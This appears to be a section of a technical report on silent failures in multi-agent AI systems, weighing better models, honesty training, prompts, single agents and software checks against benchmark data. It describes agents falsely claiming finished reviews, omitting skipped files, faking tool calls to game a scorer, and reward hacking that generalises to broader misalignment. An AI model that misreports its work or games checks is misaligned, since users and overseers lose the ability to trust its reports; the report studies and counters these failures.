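Better models have already made some workarounds unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes one in a harness, the software that runs a model's loop, supplies its tools and manages its context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's developers had the harness clear the window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the harness no longer needed to clear the window.

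However, a model released in November 2026 still sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, according to Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. It may close with a list of what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. A list of remaining work at least shows that the task is unfinished, and an orchestrator could give the rest to another subagent.

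Developers also track false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behavior. But the rate of false claims across all tasks can fall just because a model finishes more of them, even if it is no more honest about the ones it doesn't finish.

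OverclaimBench makes it possible to separate the effect of better models from the effect of fewer subagents. The table shows how often the final report misled the reader when a review was incomplete. In the main test, agents could choose whether to use subagents.

| Model | Main test | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 61% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 75% | 83% |
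| Claude Fable 5 | 75% | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95% | 96% | 100% |

In the two controlled conditions, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability among either company's models. The ranking also changed between tests, with Opus 5 misleading least often of the three Claude models in the main test but most often when it had to work alone.

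This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Opus 5 left only 28 reviews incomplete when working alone, so its 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 87%. The GPT models were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. The comparison also covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether the next will be more honest.

A better model can still produce fewer misleading reports by leaving less work unfinished. But getting further through a task without finishing it doesn't seem to help much. Smyth and colleagues found that agents falsely claimed to have completed a review about as often when they had read almost everything as when they had read under 10% of the material.

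People are also likely to give better models harder jobs and larger teams. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator METR that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. Larger teams need more reliable subagents. If failures are independent, each of 20 subagents can fail at most once in about 390 jobs for the team to have a 95% chance of no failures. For the 999 helpers in the project that Martin described, the limit is one failure in about 19,500 jobs. The developers of that project used an early version of Fable 5.2 but still gave the agents a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

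Greater ability can also help an agent defeat a check. Smyth and colleagues describe METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims about its own actions by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted they could not do them. In OverclaimBench's main test, the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%).

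The training may still have helped. Nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.6 without it, and that version might have done even worse. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI rewarded admissions on impossible tasks, while every OverclaimBench review was feasible. A model could learn to say "this document does not exist" without learning to say "I skipped 85 files". In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always admitted that a document didn't exist but often failed to report a broken reading tool.

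Measuring misleading reports as a share of incomplete reviews can also hide an improvement. Suppose a model leaves 60 of 100 reviews incomplete and writes misleading reports for 50 of them. After training, it completes 30 of those 60 reviews by going back to read the missing files. If its reports for 28 of the other 30 are misleading, the rate rises from 83% to 93% even though the number of misleading reports falls from 50 to 28.

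Training may also have changed how these models mislead. The GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs, compared with 65% for the three Claude models, but they failed to mention gaps much more often. Training that discourages false statements more than omissions could produce this pattern, but other differences between the two companies' models and software could equally explain it.

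Even after this training, an orchestrator can't rely on a GPT-5.6 subagent to disclose skipped files in a long review. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because they think models are under pressure to appear finished throughout post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. They cite a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chats, but not in tests of agents, so a developer who checks honesty only in conversation could miss the problem.

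### What instructions can change

Instructions take less effort than training, and Anthropic recommends several for Fable 5.2. If sessions start more subagents than the task needs, Anthropic advises developers to specify when to use them. It also advises making final reports and handoffs easy to follow.

*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found these models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer reports can still be incomplete. For example, a subagent might make a claim about 60 files when its evidence covers only 24.

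The guide's advice on effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, matters more for subagents. Anthropic suggests low effort for fast subagents in high-volume work, but the model is more likely to stop early at low and medium effort. For agentic work at those levels, the guide therefore provides a system prompt that tells the model to keep going while work remains. A developer who lowered the effort to save money and left out this text would make failures like D's more likely.

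A comparison within OverclaimBench suggests that a prompt's wording can greatly affect how much work an agent does. Opus 5 used no subagents in the main test and left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete. When the prompt told it to do all the work itself, it left 28 incomplete. Smyth and colleagues didn't design the two tests for this comparison, so something else may have contributed. The instruction didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest, since 59% of them were misleading in the main test and 75% were misleading with the instruction.

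Instructing models to report failures has had mixed results in tests, from no clear gain in web searches to a tenfold drop in dishonest answers after tool failures. Models may not follow an instruction at all. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. The company also advises developers to review instructions they wrote for earlier models, so developers need to retest working prompts after each upgrade.

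### One agent instead of many

An orchestrator can't lose a subagent's reply if it has no subagents. Neubig argues for this simpler design in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, drawing on experience with OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. One example is a system that splits a software fix among a manager and separate agents that reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code and verify the result. If the agent that locates the bug passes on only a summary, the others lose context they may need. The verifier also can't search for related faults, because it lacks the tools.

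Neubig would instead give one capable model general tools and all the instructions. The article was written in the time of GPT-4o, when Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The largest review in OverclaimBench, at about 381,000 tokens, would not have fit in that window, but it fits in the window of every proprietary model tested there. Larger windows have therefore strengthened the case for single agents. Neubig does recommend several agents when they act for different people or when one has access to privileged information.

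Developers can also keep a context window uncluttered without subagents. Anthropic lets a model write code that filters tool results before they enter it. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%, while the ability to start subagents improved results by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. But a filter can hide failures too. If the code keeps only lines that match a search term, it will discard an error message and return the same empty result as a search that found nothing.

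Using fewer agents also costs less. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The extra agents may not improve results enough to justify the expense. Daniel Vaughan's *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) discusses a paper of the same name by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which challenges the assumption that more agents give better results. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a coding session in which four subagents returned results out of order, until the session was harder to reason about than the code.

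For large reviews, however, the controlled experiment in OverclaimBench favors using subagents. Agents read 87.3% of the lines on average with subagents and 67.0% without. Although a larger share of the incomplete reviews misled the reader when agents used subagents, the total number of misleading reports fell by a third. Opus 5 reported the most planted defects in both conditions, 95.7% with subagents and 69.7% without.

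The main test, where the agents chose whether to use subagents, is consistent with this result. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left 43 of 105 reviews incomplete when they used subagents and 85 of 95 when they didn't. But they delegated more in some jobs than in others, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the gap.

A single agent's crash is hard to miss, an advantage that these figures don't include. Suppose an agent has a 5% risk of crashing for every ten files it reviews. If six subagents review ten files each, at least one crashes in about 26% of runs, and an average of three files per run go unreviewed. One agent reviewing all sixty files also crashes in about 26% of runs. If it has saved nothing, it loses the whole review each time, or about 16 files per run on average. The single agent loses more work, but the user gets no report and knows to try again. When a subagent crashes,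 the orchestrator is still running and can wrongly report that all 60 files were reviewed.

Using a single agent would not help in D and E. It can still stop after 24 files and claim to have done 60, and if its file tool breaks, it may return an empty list for the whole job.

Other ways of organizing several agents have their own silent failures. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares five designs. An orchestrator becomes a bottleneck, and details often get lost after several handoffs. If agents publish messages through a router, the router can drop one, and the system "fails silently, handling nothing but never crashing." Agents that share a database can continue after one of them stops, but they may duplicate each other's work or keep responding to each other indefinitely. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses. It reports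 elsewhere that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but currently struggle as long-lived peers.

### Models that can't delegate reliably

The benefit of subagents also depends on the model. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik et al., 2026) tested six models on 22 business tasks, first in an older agent loop and then in a new harness that could start subagents. The delegation tasks required the model to start one or more subagents and merge their results.

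| Model | Completion rate on delegation tasks |
| :- | -: |
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

The researchers work at Writer, which built the harness and sells Palmyra X6, the model with the highest score. The gap between the top two models is too small to be meaningful, because the 22 tasks cover nine areas, or fewer than three per area on average. The larger gaps are more informative, but they still rest on few tasks and scores from language-model judges. The old loop had no subagents, so there is no comparison with a single agent doing the same delegation tasks.

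Ali and colleagues conclude that delegation requires a minimum level of capability. Their results on the eight other kinds of task fit this conclusion. The new harness lowered quality in 7 of 48 combinations of model and task type, all involving the three smaller models. A developer with a weak model may therefore do better with one agent, while a stronger model can make good use of subagents. Even the best model fell short on about one delegation task in seven, and the scores don't show whether it reported this in its final answers. The subagents' model matters too, since orchestrators lost far fewer warnings when it was as strong as their own.

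### Failures outside the model

A better model in F's place would still have lost its reply, because the failure happened after the model had finished the review. C's model couldn't have reported the crash either, because it was no longer running. In ArcticSwarm's web research, about 95% of the errors in delegated tasks came from outside services such as the model provider. Failures like these are the main argument for building failure detection, acknowledgments and statuses whatever the model.

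The new harness that Ali and colleagues tested contains several such mechanisms. It logs each event before showing it, so a crashed run can resume from the log. It sorts failures into types such as rate limit, timeout and provider outage before deciding whether to try another provider, and it stops a model that repeats the same failing call three times. These mechanisms work the same way for all six models. But the experiment measured cost, speed and task quality, so it doesn't show how many silent failures they prevent.

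The best argument against adding such machinery is Anthropic's point that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and those assumptions go out of date. Developers can decide what to keep by asking whether a part would still be useful if the model never made a mistake. The context resets for Sonnet 4.5 fail this test, but a saved copy of F's review and a notice that C's process has ended both pass. Anthropic itself recommends keeping dedicated tools where developers need to log, trace or replay an agent's actions.

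The table shows how well each remedy addresses the failures in this report. "Partly" means the remedy can make the failure or its concealment less likely, but can't guarantee a signal.

| Failure | Better models | Honesty training and instructions | No subagents | Signals and checks in software |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| C crashes | No | No | The user gets no report and notices | Yes, with a failure detector |
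| F's reply goes missing | No | No | There is no such reply to lose | Yes, with acknowledgments and a saved copy |
| D stops early and hides it | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, by counting file reads |
| E's tool breaks and E returns an empty list | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, by counting successful reads |
| The orchestrator leaves out a gap | Partly | Partly | There is no handoff to lose it | Yes, if a program inserts the counts |
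| The orchestrator never assigns a file | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, by comparing the plan with the request |
| An agent reads a defect but doesn't notice it | Partly | No | No | No |

Software does well in most rows because someone can specify in advance what should have arrived or what an agent should have read. In the last row, no one can list in advance the defects a reviewer should find. A reviewer that misses a defect has no error to report, and its trace looks the same as that of a reviewer whose file had no defects. A more capable model would help there, and so might a second reviewer that tends to miss different defects.
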